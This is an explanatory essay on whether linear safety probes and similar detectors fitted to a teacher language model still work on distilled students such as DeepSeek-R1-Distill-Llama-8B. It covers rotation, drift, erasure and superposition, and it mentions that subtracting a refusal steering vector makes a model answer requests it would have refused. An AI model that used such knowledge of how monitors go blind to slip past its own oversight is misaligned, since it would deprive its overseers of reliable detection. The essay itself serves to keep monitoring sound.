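# Whether distilled student models keep the internal structure that safety detectors rely on

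## Distillation, safety detectors and the question of transfer

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to get a smaller, cheaper model that behaves much like a large one. Safety detectors use the numbers a language model computes internally to flag conditions such as a harmful request, and developers fit each detector to one particular model. Most forms of distillation don't directly constrain the student's internal numbers, so a detector fitted to the teacher may or may not work on the student.

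Suppose a team serves DeepSeek-R1, the 671-billion-parameter reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The team runs a small classifier on R1's internals that catches most requests for help with weapons or break-ins and rarely flags anything else. Because R1 is expensive to run, the team is about to replace it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a student with about eight billion parameters. The student's answers look much like R1's, but it is less clear whether the classifier will work on the student. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that fitting a new classifier means collecting labelled prompts, recording the student's internals and training again, which an auditor would rather not do for every release. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language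 Models* (2026) reports that teams often train such monitors once and then keep them fixed while the underlying model changes.

### What a detector reads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The vector's length is the model's width, which is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Detectors usually read the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs passed from layer to layer. After ten layers, a token's residual-stream vector is its starting vector plus what those ten layers added. Because layers add to the sum instead of overwriting it, later layers and detectors can still read what an early layer added.

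The most common detector is a probe, a small and usually linear classifier trained on activations. A linear probe has a list of weights w, one per coordinate, and an offset b, and it gives an activation x the score w·x + b. Suppose activations have three coordinates, with w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2. A prompt whose activation is (2, −1, 0.5) then scores 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the probe flags everything above zero, it flags this prompt. If the activation moves to (4, −1, 1.5), the score is still 0.7, because moves at right angles to w don't change a linear probe's score. A much shorter move in the direction opposite to w could bring the score below zero, and the probe would no longer flag the prompt.

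A developer gets w and b by running labelled prompts through the model, recording the activations at one layer and fitting a logistic regression to them. Good training prompts include harmless and harmful requests with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so that the wording alone doesn't reveal the label. Tsatsos also standardises each coordinate first, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. These means and standard deviations are part of the probe, so a frozen probe, one applied unchanged to another model, still uses the original values.

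Probes add little to running costs because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that using a second language model to read every exchange could double those costs. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. If three harmful prompts score 2.1, 0.9 and −0.2, and two harmless ones score 0.4 and −1.0, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. This calculation doesn't use a threshold. If a new model lowered all five scores by 1.5, the AUC would stay at 0.83, but a probe with its threshold at zero would catch only one of the three harmful prompts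 instead of two. A team whose filter uses a fixed threshold therefore can't conclude from an unchanged AUC that the filter still works as well.

AUC also compresses differences near the top of its range. Suppose the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and let the separation d be the distance between their means in standard deviations. Then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Separations of 1, 2 and 3 give AUCs of 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. A probe's separation can therefore fall by a third, from 3 to 2, while its AUC falls by only 0.06.

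Two other tools, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, depend on the same coordinates. Developers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. A common way to compute one is to subtract the mean activation on requests the model answers from the mean on requests it refuses. Adding this vector at a middle layer may make the model refuse to give a cake recipe, and subtracting it may make the model answer requests it would have refused. For steering to work on a new model, the later layers must still respond to the direction in the same way, which reading the direction does not require. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of many thousands of feature directions and represents each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. For example, an activation might be 3.1 times a direction that is active on text about explosives plus 0.7 times one that is active on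 questions. A developer can then use the explosives feature as a detector.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its classic form. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, z for each class and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. In the paper's example, an image classifier that sees a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two carries information about how the classifier generalises. If the three classes have logits of 6, 2 and −2, their probabilities at T = 1 are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. A student trained on those learns little beyond "BMW". At T = 4 the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the ranking of the wrong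 answers has a real effect on training. The student trains at the same temperature and returns to T = 1 afterwards.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two softened distributions, which Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, write as an average over the training inputs x:

L = average over x of Σᵢ tᵢ(x) log( tᵢ(x) / sᵢ(x) )

Here t is the teacher's distribution and s is the student's. The loss is zero only when the two agree. In a language model, the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, and the loss compares the two distributions at every position in the text. Developers often add a second, smaller term for the correct answer. The gradients of the soft term shrink as 1/T², where T is the temperature, so Hinton and colleagues multiply that term by T² to keep the two terms in balance when they change T. At very high temperatures, distillation amounts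 to matching the teacher's and student's logits by squared error.

A teacher's soft targets can transfer a lot to a student. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained alone and 74 when trained with the teacher's soft targets, while the teacher itself made 67. In another run, the student never saw a 3 in training but still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after a correction to a single bias term. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes the transferred knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", independent of any particular set of parameters. On that view, a student that computes the same mapping in a different way has lost nothing, but a probe is fitted to the particular way a model computes it.

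A simpler form of distillation, now common for reasoning models, skips the teacher's probabilities and trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. DeepSeek made its distilled models this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a training set of 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, which comes to about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned each student on this set for two to three passes with the usual next-token objective. At each position, the student is trained on the one token in the text, without the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives. The method needs no access to the teacher's internals, and the two models need not share a vocabulary.

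Calling R1 "the teacher" is slightly loose, because the finished model, which our team probes, did not write the student's training text. About 600,000 of the samples are reasoning traces from an intermediate checkpoint saved after R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek kept only the traces with correct answers. The other 200,000 or so came through the pipeline of DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general model.

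The remaining form of distillation does constrain the student's internals, by training its hidden states, another name for activations, to match the teacher's. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, added a loss term that pulls the student's hidden-state vectors towards the directions of the teacher's. Removing this term lowered the student's score on GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, by 1.46 points from 77.0. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes other methods that penalise the squared distance between the two vectors.

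A teacher's probe should sometimes keep working on the student under this form, but there are two limitations, both of which come up in *LEAF* (2025), a paper on distilling text-embedding models. First, the published DistilBERT code appears to apply the term only at the last layer, so the term doesn't protect a probe in the middle of the network. Second, the term requires the teacher and student to have the same width. When their widths differ, the usual solution is to train a linear map W alongside the student and compare the teacher's activation with W times the student's. The student then matches the teacher only after W is applied, so a probe fitted to the teacher would need W applied to the student's activations first.

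### Where the student's weights come from

Students also differ in their starting weights, the ones they have before distillation begins. These weights determine what the student already contains, and they may well matter more for detectors than the loss, which determines what training pulls the student towards.

Sanh and colleagues started DistilBERT with every second layer of its teacher, which works because the two models have the same width. Starting from random weights instead lowered its GLUE score by 3.69 points, more than removing any single term of the loss did. DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 6 layers instead of 12 and 82 million parameters instead of 124 million, probably also started with layers copied from its teacher. Its model card, Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2*, describes a training procedure similar to DistilBERT's but doesn't mention copied layers.

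Pruning removes parts of a trained teacher, and distillation then repairs the damage. According to Haskins and Adams, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth is Llama-3.1-8B with whole layers removed, followed by distillation from output probabilities on 94 billion tokens. That is several times as much text as the DeepSeek students were trained on, even counting repeated passes.

The DeepSeek students started from models that other companies had trained. Four began as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, two of them specialised for mathematics, and two began as Llama models. The largest student, with 70 billion parameters, began from a Llama model that had already been instruction-tuned, so it had safety training before distillation.

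| Weights before distillation | Example | Teacher | Width compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | DistilBERT variant | BERT | Same |
| Every second teacher layer | DistilBERT, and probably DistilGPT-2 | BERT, GPT-2 | Same |
| Teacher with layers removed | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth | Llama-3.1-8B | Same |
| Separately trained model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 4,096 against 7,168 |

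### Transfer from the teacher and transfer from the starting checkpoint

Our team wanted to know whether its R1 probe would work on the student. The probe can't be applied directly because the two models have different widths. R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives that model a width of 7,168. The probe therefore has 7,168 weights, while the student's activations have 4,096 entries, so the product w·x is undefined. Truncating the weight vector to 4,096 entries would make the code run, but there is no reason to expect coordinate 12 of R1 to represent the same thing as coordinate 12 of a model that Meta trained separately. Comparing the student with the teacher requires a map between their activation spaces.

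Suppose the team also has an old probe, with 4,096 weights, from when it served Llama-3.1-8B. The student has the same architecture and tokeniser as Llama-3.1-8B, so layer 17 of one corresponds to layer 17 of the other, and the old probe runs on the student unchanged. The team can measure in an afternoon whether it still separates harmful from harmless requests. Tsatsos makes this comparison for the DeepSeek students, and "transfer to a distilled model" in that work means transfer from the student's starting checkpoint. The result does not justify carrying over a probe from R1, because nobody ran that experiment.

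When a student is built from the teacher's own layers, comparing it with the teacher is nearly the same as comparing it with its starting checkpoint. DistilGPT-2 has the same width as GPT-2, so a GPT-2 probe can run on it once someone chooses which of its 6 layers to match with the probed layer of GPT-2's 12. If DistilGPT-2 was initialized from copied GPT-2 layers, its starting checkpoint was half a GPT-2 that nobody would have deployed or monitored, so the teacher is the only useful source of a probe. The teacher is also the only useful source for a student trained from random weights, because that student's starting checkpoint held no signal to detect. But equal width is then weaker evidence that the teacher's probe will work. Reordering the coordinates of a network's residual stream, and its weights to match, leaves the outputs identical but can make an old probe give wrong readings. Nothing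 in particular pushes training from random weights toward the teacher's ordering unless the loss rewards it.

### Working, drifted or erased

Once a frozen probe can run on the student, it may work, or it may fail because of drift or erasure. Drift means that the signal is still in the activations but has moved. Erasure means that even a new probe could no longer recover the signal from the activations.

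The three-number probe from earlier can illustrate drift. It scored the activation (2, −1, 0.5) at 0.7 and flagged it. If the student stores the same information with the first two coordinates swapped, as (−1, 2, 0.5), the old probe gives −0.8 and no longer flags the request. A new probe with the first two weights also swapped gives 0.7 again. Under erasure, harmful and harmless prompts would land in the same region of activation space, and no choice of weights would separate them.

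A frozen probe can have a low AUC on a student model either because the student has lost the information the probe detects or because it encodes that information differently. To tell these cases apart, researchers can train a new probe on the student's activations, using the same labelled prompts and layer, and measure how much of the lost AUC it recovers. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran this check on models after routine fine-tuning, and the typical new probe recovered nearly all of the loss.

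If the frozen probe works, the team can keep it, though it should reset the threshold on the student's own scores for the reason given above. If the signal has drifted, the team can try to repair the probe, perhaps with little effort. It can retrain the probe with labels, or it can run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fit a map A from the new activations back to the old coordinates, and score w·(Ax) + b with the original probe. If the signal has been erased, neither repair will work, because a linear probe has nothing left to read at that layer. The team would have to look at other layers, add a separate classifier that reads the text, or change how it distils.

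A finding of erasure is tentative because the test covers only one kind of probe at one layer. The student may encode the same distinction non-linearly or a few layers later. A successful retrained probe can also mislead, since it may have learned to detect alarming words in the prompt, which any model has to represent in some way, rather than the signal the old probe used. Tsatsos guards against this by scoring a classifier given only the prompt's text on the same test prompts.

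Drift is the easiest of these failures to miss. A probe of the wrong width fails with an error on its first run, but a drifted probe of the right width keeps producing plausible scores, so the team will notice the problem only if it retests the probe on labelled prompts.

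## What theory says a student must keep

Most distillation constrains a student only through its outputs, and many different sets of activations can produce the same outputs. For example, suppose a model's last layer computes an activation h and multiplies it by an output matrix U to get the logits Uh. If the earlier weights are changed so that the last layer produces Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and U is replaced with UA⁻¹, the logits are still UA⁻¹Ah = Uh, so no test of the model's behaviour can reveal the change.

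A frozen probe's scores do change, from w·h + b to w·Ah + b, which equals (Aᵀw)·h + b. In the original coordinates, the probe now measures activations along Aᵀw instead of w. Suppose w = (1, 0) and A is a quarter turn that sends (h₁, h₂) to (−h₂, h₁). Before adding b, the probe's score changes from h₁ to −h₂. If the first coordinate carried harmfulness and the second carried prompt length, the team's harmfulness detector now gives higher scores to shorter prompts. This is drift, since a new probe with weights A⁻ᵀw gives the original scores.

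At the last layer, a student that imitates its teacher perfectly can differ from it only by such a change of coordinates. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models of equal width give identical logits on every input, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof assumes that the activations span all the available dimensions and that both output matrices have full rank. Biases in the output layer also allow a constant shift, which can cause a fixed threshold to misclassify inputs but doesn't change the AUC. A perfect imitator's last layer therefore keeps everything a linear probe could read from the teacher's. However, detectors usually read middle layers, and Lee and Kondor caution that those may behave differently.

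A simple case shows why distillation constrains a student's middle layers less than its outputs. In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, Phuong and Lampert (2019) studied teachers and students that are both linear classifiers. Given at least as many training examples as input dimensions, the student recovers the teacher's weight vector exactly. If the student is a deep linear network, its weight vector is a product of several matrices, and the result determines only that product. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged but multiplies the activations between the two matrices by A.

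### What normalisation layers permit

A transformer allows fewer of these changes in its residual stream because it normalises the stream before each layer uses it. RMSNorm, the version in Llama and Qwen models, divides an activation by its root-mean-square size, which is proportional to its length. Doubling the first coordinate of (3, 4) gives (6, 4) and raises the length from 5 to about 7.2, but doubling the first coordinate of (0, 5) leaves its length unchanged. The divisor would therefore change more for some activations than for others, and the next weight matrix could not undo that because it is the same for every input.

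Rotations and reflections preserve length, so applying them before or after RMSNorm gives the same result. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this fact to compress language models. A developer can apply any orthogonal matrix Q (any combination of rotations and reflections) to everything the layers write into the residual stream, and the outputs stay the same if the weights that read the stream apply Qᵀ, which undoes Q. All layers must share the same Q because they add to one running sum.

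RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the next weight matrix can absorb these scales, so they don't tie the model to its coordinates. LayerNorm, the older version in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so it treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others. *SliceGPT* moves this subtraction into neighbouring weights, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

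Uniformly rescaling the residual stream also leaves the model's outputs unchanged, because RMSNorm ignores the overall scale of its input, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows. Doubling the stream would double w·x in a frozen probe but leave b the same. The probe would still rank prompts correctly, but its threshold would be in the wrong place.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists how the weights in other parts of a transformer can change without affecting its output. Inside an attention head, the query and key weights can absorb any invertible map between them, and so can the value and output weights. In a feed-forward layer with the common GELU activation function, the hidden neurons can only be reordered. A probe on an attention head's values is therefore even less protected from such changes than one on the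 residual stream.

### Why a starting checkpoint anchors the coordinates

Training from random weights produces an arbitrary one of these equivalent versions. When Theus and colleagues interpolated between the weights of independently trained GPT-2 models, the loss stayed low only after they aligned the models, using one orthogonal matrix for the residual stream and separate matchings for neurons and attention heads. The models had apparently learned similar computations in different coordinates.

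A student that starts from an existing checkpoint inherits that checkpoint's coordinates, and training puts little pressure on it to replace them wholesale. Rotating the entire residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along such rotations, and plain gradient descent does not push the stream to rotate as a whole. It can still move particular directions in the stream as it changes what the model computes. Optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, can also drift somewhat along these rotations.

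Phuong and Lampert's linear case suggests another reason. Every gradient update lies in the span of the training inputs, so training cannot change the component of the weight vector orthogonal to that span. In their student, which starts at zero, this component stays zero, but a student that starts from a checkpoint would keep the checkpoint's component. If the same holds for large non-linear networks, which is a guess, distillation on a narrow range of text would leave much of the starting model in place.

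Preliminary measurements by Tsatsos, who compared activations on the same prompts before and after training, fit this picture. The DeepSeek students had average cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 with their starting checkpoints, while models trained by reinforcement learning alone stayed at 0.9998 or above. A few very large coordinates can inflate these similarities, but a random rotation of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream would typically bring them within about 0.02 of zero.

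### When the outputs only nearly match

The guarantee for the last layer can fail when a student copies its teacher imperfectly, as every real student does. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models' outputs can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map connects their activations.

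A language model stores an output vector for each token and gives the highest probability to the token whose vector best matches the activation. The proof starts with a model whose activations each lie closest to one token's vector. It builds a second model by shuffling which vector belongs to which token and moving each activation with its token's vector. Both models predict the same top token, and their predictions differ only in how they rank the other tokens. As all the output vectors get longer, the top token's probability approaches 1 in both models and the KL divergence between them approaches zero. But the activations don't change, so their arrangement still differs between the two models.

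KL divergence tolerates this because it weights each error by the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million and the student gives it one in a billion, the loss rises by only about six millionths of a nat (the natural-logarithm unit of information), but the squared error in that token's log-probability is about 48. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small squared error across all the logits guarantees similar final activations, up to a linear map. It also proves that this squared error is at most the KL divergence times 4(ln τ)²/τ, where τ is a lower limit on the probabilities that both models assign. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so τ is at most 1/50,000 and the factor is at least 23 million, which makes the bound too loose to be of much use for a real student.

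The 2026 paper also shows this loss in image classifiers. The teacher learned to recognise 33 classes of bird and 33 attributes, such as crest colour. A linear classifier recovered the attribute from the teacher's final representation with 92% accuracy. Students trained with KL divergence classified the birds slightly better than the teacher, at 93% against 91%. However, newly trained linear classifiers recovered the attribute from these students with only 6% accuracy, where chance is 3%. For students trained to match logits, they recovered it with 72% to 75% accuracy.

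In the KL students, the attribute was almost entirely erased from the layer tested. But that layer had only ten numbers, which leaves little room for information that does not help reduce the loss, and earlier layers may have kept the attribute. The experiment did not include language models. According to the theory, when students match logits, the concepts that strongly affect the logits are the best protected. A distinction that determines whether a model refuses may therefore survive better than one the model represents but seldom acts on, though this work did not test that.

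### What a rotation costs a frozen probe

If the signal survives but its direction turns, the loss for a frozen probe follows from the earlier formula for the AUC of normally distributed scores. Tsatsos derives that formula as follows. Suppose the scores have spread σ in both classes and the class means lie d′σ apart. The difference between the scores of a random unsafe prompt and a random safe one has mean d′σ and spread σ√2, because the variances add. It is therefore positive with probability Φ(d′/√2), which is the AUC.

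Now picture the two classes as equal round clouds in activation space, with w pointing from the safe centre to the unsafe one. In the student, the line between the centres keeps its length but turns by an angle θ. The probe measures only the part of that line along w, which is shorter by a factor of cos θ. Round clouds have the same spread in every direction, so the separation falls from d′ to d′ cos θ, and

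AUC = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2)

With d′ = 2, the AUC is 0.92 before any rotation. A rotation of 30° multiplies the separation by 0.87 and lowers the AUC only to 0.89. The rotations of 17° to 35° that Tsatsos measured would leave 96% to 82% of the student's separation. But a random rotation of the whole 4,096-dimensional stream would typically leave the safety direction within a degree or so of a right angle to w, and the AUC close to 0.5, without changing the model's outputs.

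Real clouds are not round, and their spread along w can matter more than the angle. If the student rotates the safety direction by 30° and also doubles the spread of both classes along w, the separation halves again to 0.87 and the AUC falls to 0.73. Doubling the spread with no rotation gives 0.76, the same as a rotation of 60°. For clouds of any shape, the separation that the probe measures is

w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

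where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within each class. The angle between the old and new safety directions affects the numerator, but it carries no information about the denominator.

| Change in the student, starting from d′ = 2 | Separation along w | AUC of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Safety direction rotates by 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 |
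| Safety direction rotates by 60° | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Spread along w doubles | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Rotation by 30° and doubled spread along w | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Class centres also move 2 apart at right angles to w | 2.00 | 0.92 |

The last row shows that a large angle can wrongly suggest a probe has got worse. If the student pushes the class centres two units further apart at right angles to w, the safety direction turns by 45° and the full separation grows to 2.83. A new probe could reach an AUC of 0.98. The frozen probe captures only 71% (cos 45°) of the full separation, but it works as well as before. Lee and Kondor call a direction probe-invisible if it is at right angles to every probe in a set. A single probe on Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 coordinates leaves 4,095 such dimensions, so a student can change a great deal without affecting that probe.

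### More features than dimensions

A student narrower than its teacher may not have room for some of the teacher's information. However, networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so the number of dimensions does not set a simple limit. For example, three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120° apart. When only the first is active, with strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a later layer can clip to zero. When the first two are both active with strength 1, reading along either of their directions gives 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

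Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, turn this idea into a minimum width for students. Let the teacher have F features, each inactive with probability α. Drawing on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, they estimate that each dimension can hold g(α) features:

g(α) = 1 / ((1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α)))

A student of width d can then hold at most d·g(α) features, and the critical width, below which it must drop some, is

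d* = F / g(α)

The theorem assumes that the teacher's features are sparse, that the student's capacity goes to the most important features first, and that the width of the student's hidden layer is the main bottleneck. Under these assumptions, the distillation loss is at least the sum, over all dropped features, of each feature's importance times its mean squared activation.

Sarkar and Deka first tested the formula on toy autoencoders whose features were known. Their 48 configurations combined 10, 20 or 40 features with four teacher widths and four sparsity levels from 0.80 to 0.99. They trained students at every width up to the teacher's, with 20 random seeds each. The predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.93. A version of the formula that allowed only one feature per dimension fit poorly.

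The next test used Pythia-410M, an open language model with a width of 1,024. A sparse autoencoder at layer 12 extracted 28,665 regularly active features, with a sparsity of α ≈ 0.992. At that sparsity, the formula allows about 27 features per dimension, which gives a critical width of 1,065. Among students of five widths trained with KL divergence, the wider ones ended with lower loss, as predicted, from 1.32 nats per token at width 128 to 0.59 at width 1,024.

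The order is convincing, but the formula is less solid than a theorem should be. The critical width exceeds the teacher's width. By the formula, Pythia-410M can hold 27,568 features, about 1,100 fewer than the autoencoder found in it, so either the limit is not strict or some of the counted features are not distinct. The formula also breaks down for dense features. As α approaches zero, g(α) grows without limit, as if features that are always active took up no room, but Sarkar and Deka list g(0) as 1.

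The student of width 1,024 has the same shape as its teacher, so it could in principle match the teacher perfectly. Its loss of 0.59 nats must therefore come mostly from limited training, although Sarkar and Deka attribute it to the architecture. They subtract this loss as a baseline before fitting the formula to the other widths. The resulting fit is close (R² = 0.993) but is based on only five students.

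### Whether rare safety features go first

If students allocate capacity by importance, they drop the least important features first. The formula predicts that a student of width 128 keeps 3,446 features and drops 25,219, or 88%. Broad concepts still survived at that width. Sarkar and Deka trained new probes for six of them, including French, legal text and medical text, and accuracy differed from the teacher's by 1.3 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 94.1% for sports text and rose from 84.0% to 86.9% for code. Sarkar and Deka's explanation is that hundreds of features support each broad concept and the student keeps the most important ones.

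That study did not test individual features or anything related to safety, so the rest is inference. On Pythia, Sarkar and Deka measure a feature's importance by its mean squared activation over ordinary text, so rare features tend to score low. A feature active on one token in 100 with strength 1 would have an importance of 0.01. A feature for nerve-agent precursors, active on one token in 50,000 with strength 5, would have an importance of 0.0005, twenty times less. The count excluded features active on fewer than one token in 100,000.

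By this reasoning, a general probe for harmful requests is fairly likely to keep working after distillation, because the broad concept it detects probably draws on many features. A detector for one narrow hazard, or one built on a single sparse autoencoder feature, is more likely to fail. The distillation data could change which detectors are at greater risk. A training set with many dangerous requests and refusals would make the relevant features common and give them a large effect on the loss, whereas a set of mostly mathematics and code would make them even rarer.

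The width argument also applies differently to our team's two probes. DeepSeek-R1 is much wider than its Llama student, so the student may not have room for some of the fine detail that an R1 detector reads. The old Llama-3.1-8B probe reads features that already fit in a model exactly as wide as the student. Distillation may still have overwritten those features, but not because the student had too few dimensions.

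## How the distillation loss shapes the student's activation space

The distillation loss influences which of the teacher's distinctions a student keeps and how it arranges them, within the limits of what the student's width lets it represent. Several groups have trained students with different losses and measured the geometry of their activations, usually with anisotropy, effective rank or centered kernel alignment (CKA).

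### Measuring the shape of a set of activations

Suppose a team records one layer's activations on n prompts, stacks them as the rows of a matrix X and subtracts the mean row. The squared singular values σᵢ² of X are proportional to the variance along its principal directions, so direction i has a share pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ² of the total. The activations are isotropic if all directions have equal shares and anisotropic if a few dominate. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) measures anisotropy as the largest share, p₁. Effective rank turns the shares into a count of directions:

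effective rank = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

If four directions each have 25% of the variance, the anisotropy is 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the anisotropy is 0.7 and the effective rank falls to 2.6, although all four directions still carry variance. Some papers, including *Latent Thinking Optimization*, compute the shares for effective rank from singular values without squaring them, which would give 3.6 in the second example. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

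Many papers use the average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations instead. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) show that this number approaches 1 when the mean activation is far from zero and drops to about 0 once the mean is subtracted, however the activations are spread around it. In GPT-2, the entries of the mean activation ranged from −32 to 198.

CKA compares two models on the same prompts. If X and Y hold their centred activations, then

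CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the two models can have different widths. Rotating either model's activations leaves CKA unchanged, so a rotation could reduce a frozen probe to guessing while CKA stays at 1.

CKA can also stay high when a signal has been erased. Take four prompts and two models of width 2:

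| Prompt | Teacher's activation | Student's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Harmless 1 | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| Harmful 2 | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
| Harmless 2 | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

The teacher's second coordinate separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, but no linear probe on the student exceeds an AUC of 0.5. CKA between the two models is still 160,000/160,016, or 0.9999, because the first coordinate matches in both and is much larger than the second; without the first coordinate, CKA would be 0.

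### Low rank without lost information

In *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck*, Thayani (2026) distilled CLIP, an image model trained on pictures and captions, into small convolutional networks. The loss was one minus the cosine similarity between the student's and teacher's embeddings of each image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the teacher had an effective rank of 88.68. Students with 0.5, 2 and 8 million parameters had effective ranks of 15.91, 16.62 and 16.66, so a sixteenfold increase in parameters made almost no difference.

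Thayani attributes the collapse to the loss because students with other architectures also collapsed. A hybrid network reached 14.54 and a small transformer 8.70. But those students used the same cosine loss, so the comparison mainly rules out the convolutional architecture as the cause. A student that matched the direction of every teacher embedding would have roughly the teacher's rank, so these students probably learned the teacher's leading directions and fitted the rest poorly.

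Changing the loss did change the rank. Thayani added InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that pulls together two altered copies of the same image and pushes all other images away. A second variant used a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together images of the same class. Thayani then trained a new linear probe to classify images from each student's activations, and repeated the experiment with a different teacher, DINOv2, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The table gives results for the two-million-parameter student, averaged over three runs.

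| Teacher and data | Loss | Effective rank | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 10 classes | Cosine | 16.75 | 72.2% |
| CLIP, 10 classes | Cosine + InfoNCE | 40.75 | 54.2% |
| CLIP, 10 classes | Cosine + supervised contrastive | 8.01 | 71.7% |
| DINOv2, 100 classes | Cosine | 54.49 | 40.7% |
| DINOv2, 100 classes | Cosine + InfoNCE | 88.14 | 37.0% |
| DINOv2, 100 classes | Cosine + supervised contrastive | 21.69 | 28.4% |

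With ten classes, InfoNCE more than doubled the rank but lowered accuracy by 18.1 points, while the student with a rank of only 8 did about as well as the baseline. InfoNCE pushes all images apart, including those of the same class. In the 16 leading directions, the average share of variance between classes fell from 27% to 9%, and the new directions added little class information.

Ten class centres span at most nine dimensions, so a rank of 8 can be nearly enough to separate them. A hundred centres can span 99, which may be why the supervised loss did badly on CIFAR-100. Raising that loss's temperature from 0.05 to 1 weakened the clustering, and raised the rank from 16 to 32 and accuracy from 24% to 34%. Low rank can therefore accompany lost information, but it doesn't prove that information was lost.

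A harmfulness probe needs only one direction, and that direction may carry very little variance. If it carries 0.1% of the total, adding it to a student with an effective rank of 17 raises the rank to about 17.1. A probe could still use it to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts if each kind forms a tight group along it. So a team can't tell whether the student has kept the signal its detector needs by checking whether the effective rank dropped.

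*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) gives a further reason not to treat anisotropy as damage. Rudman and Eickhoff added a term to the fine-tuning loss that could make activations more or less anisotropic. Across three language models and nine tasks, increasing anisotropy tended to improve performance.

### Few measurements on distilled language models

Few studies directly compare the rank or anisotropy of a language-model teacher and its student. Rudman and colleagues measured BERT and DistilBERT layer by layer with IsoScore, which is roughly the fraction of dimensions that the activations use evenly. All the contextual models in the study scored below 0.18, which for a width of 768 means fewer than about 140 evenly used dimensions. BERT is itself highly anisotropic, so DistilBERT's anisotropy is not in itself a sign that distillation damaged it.

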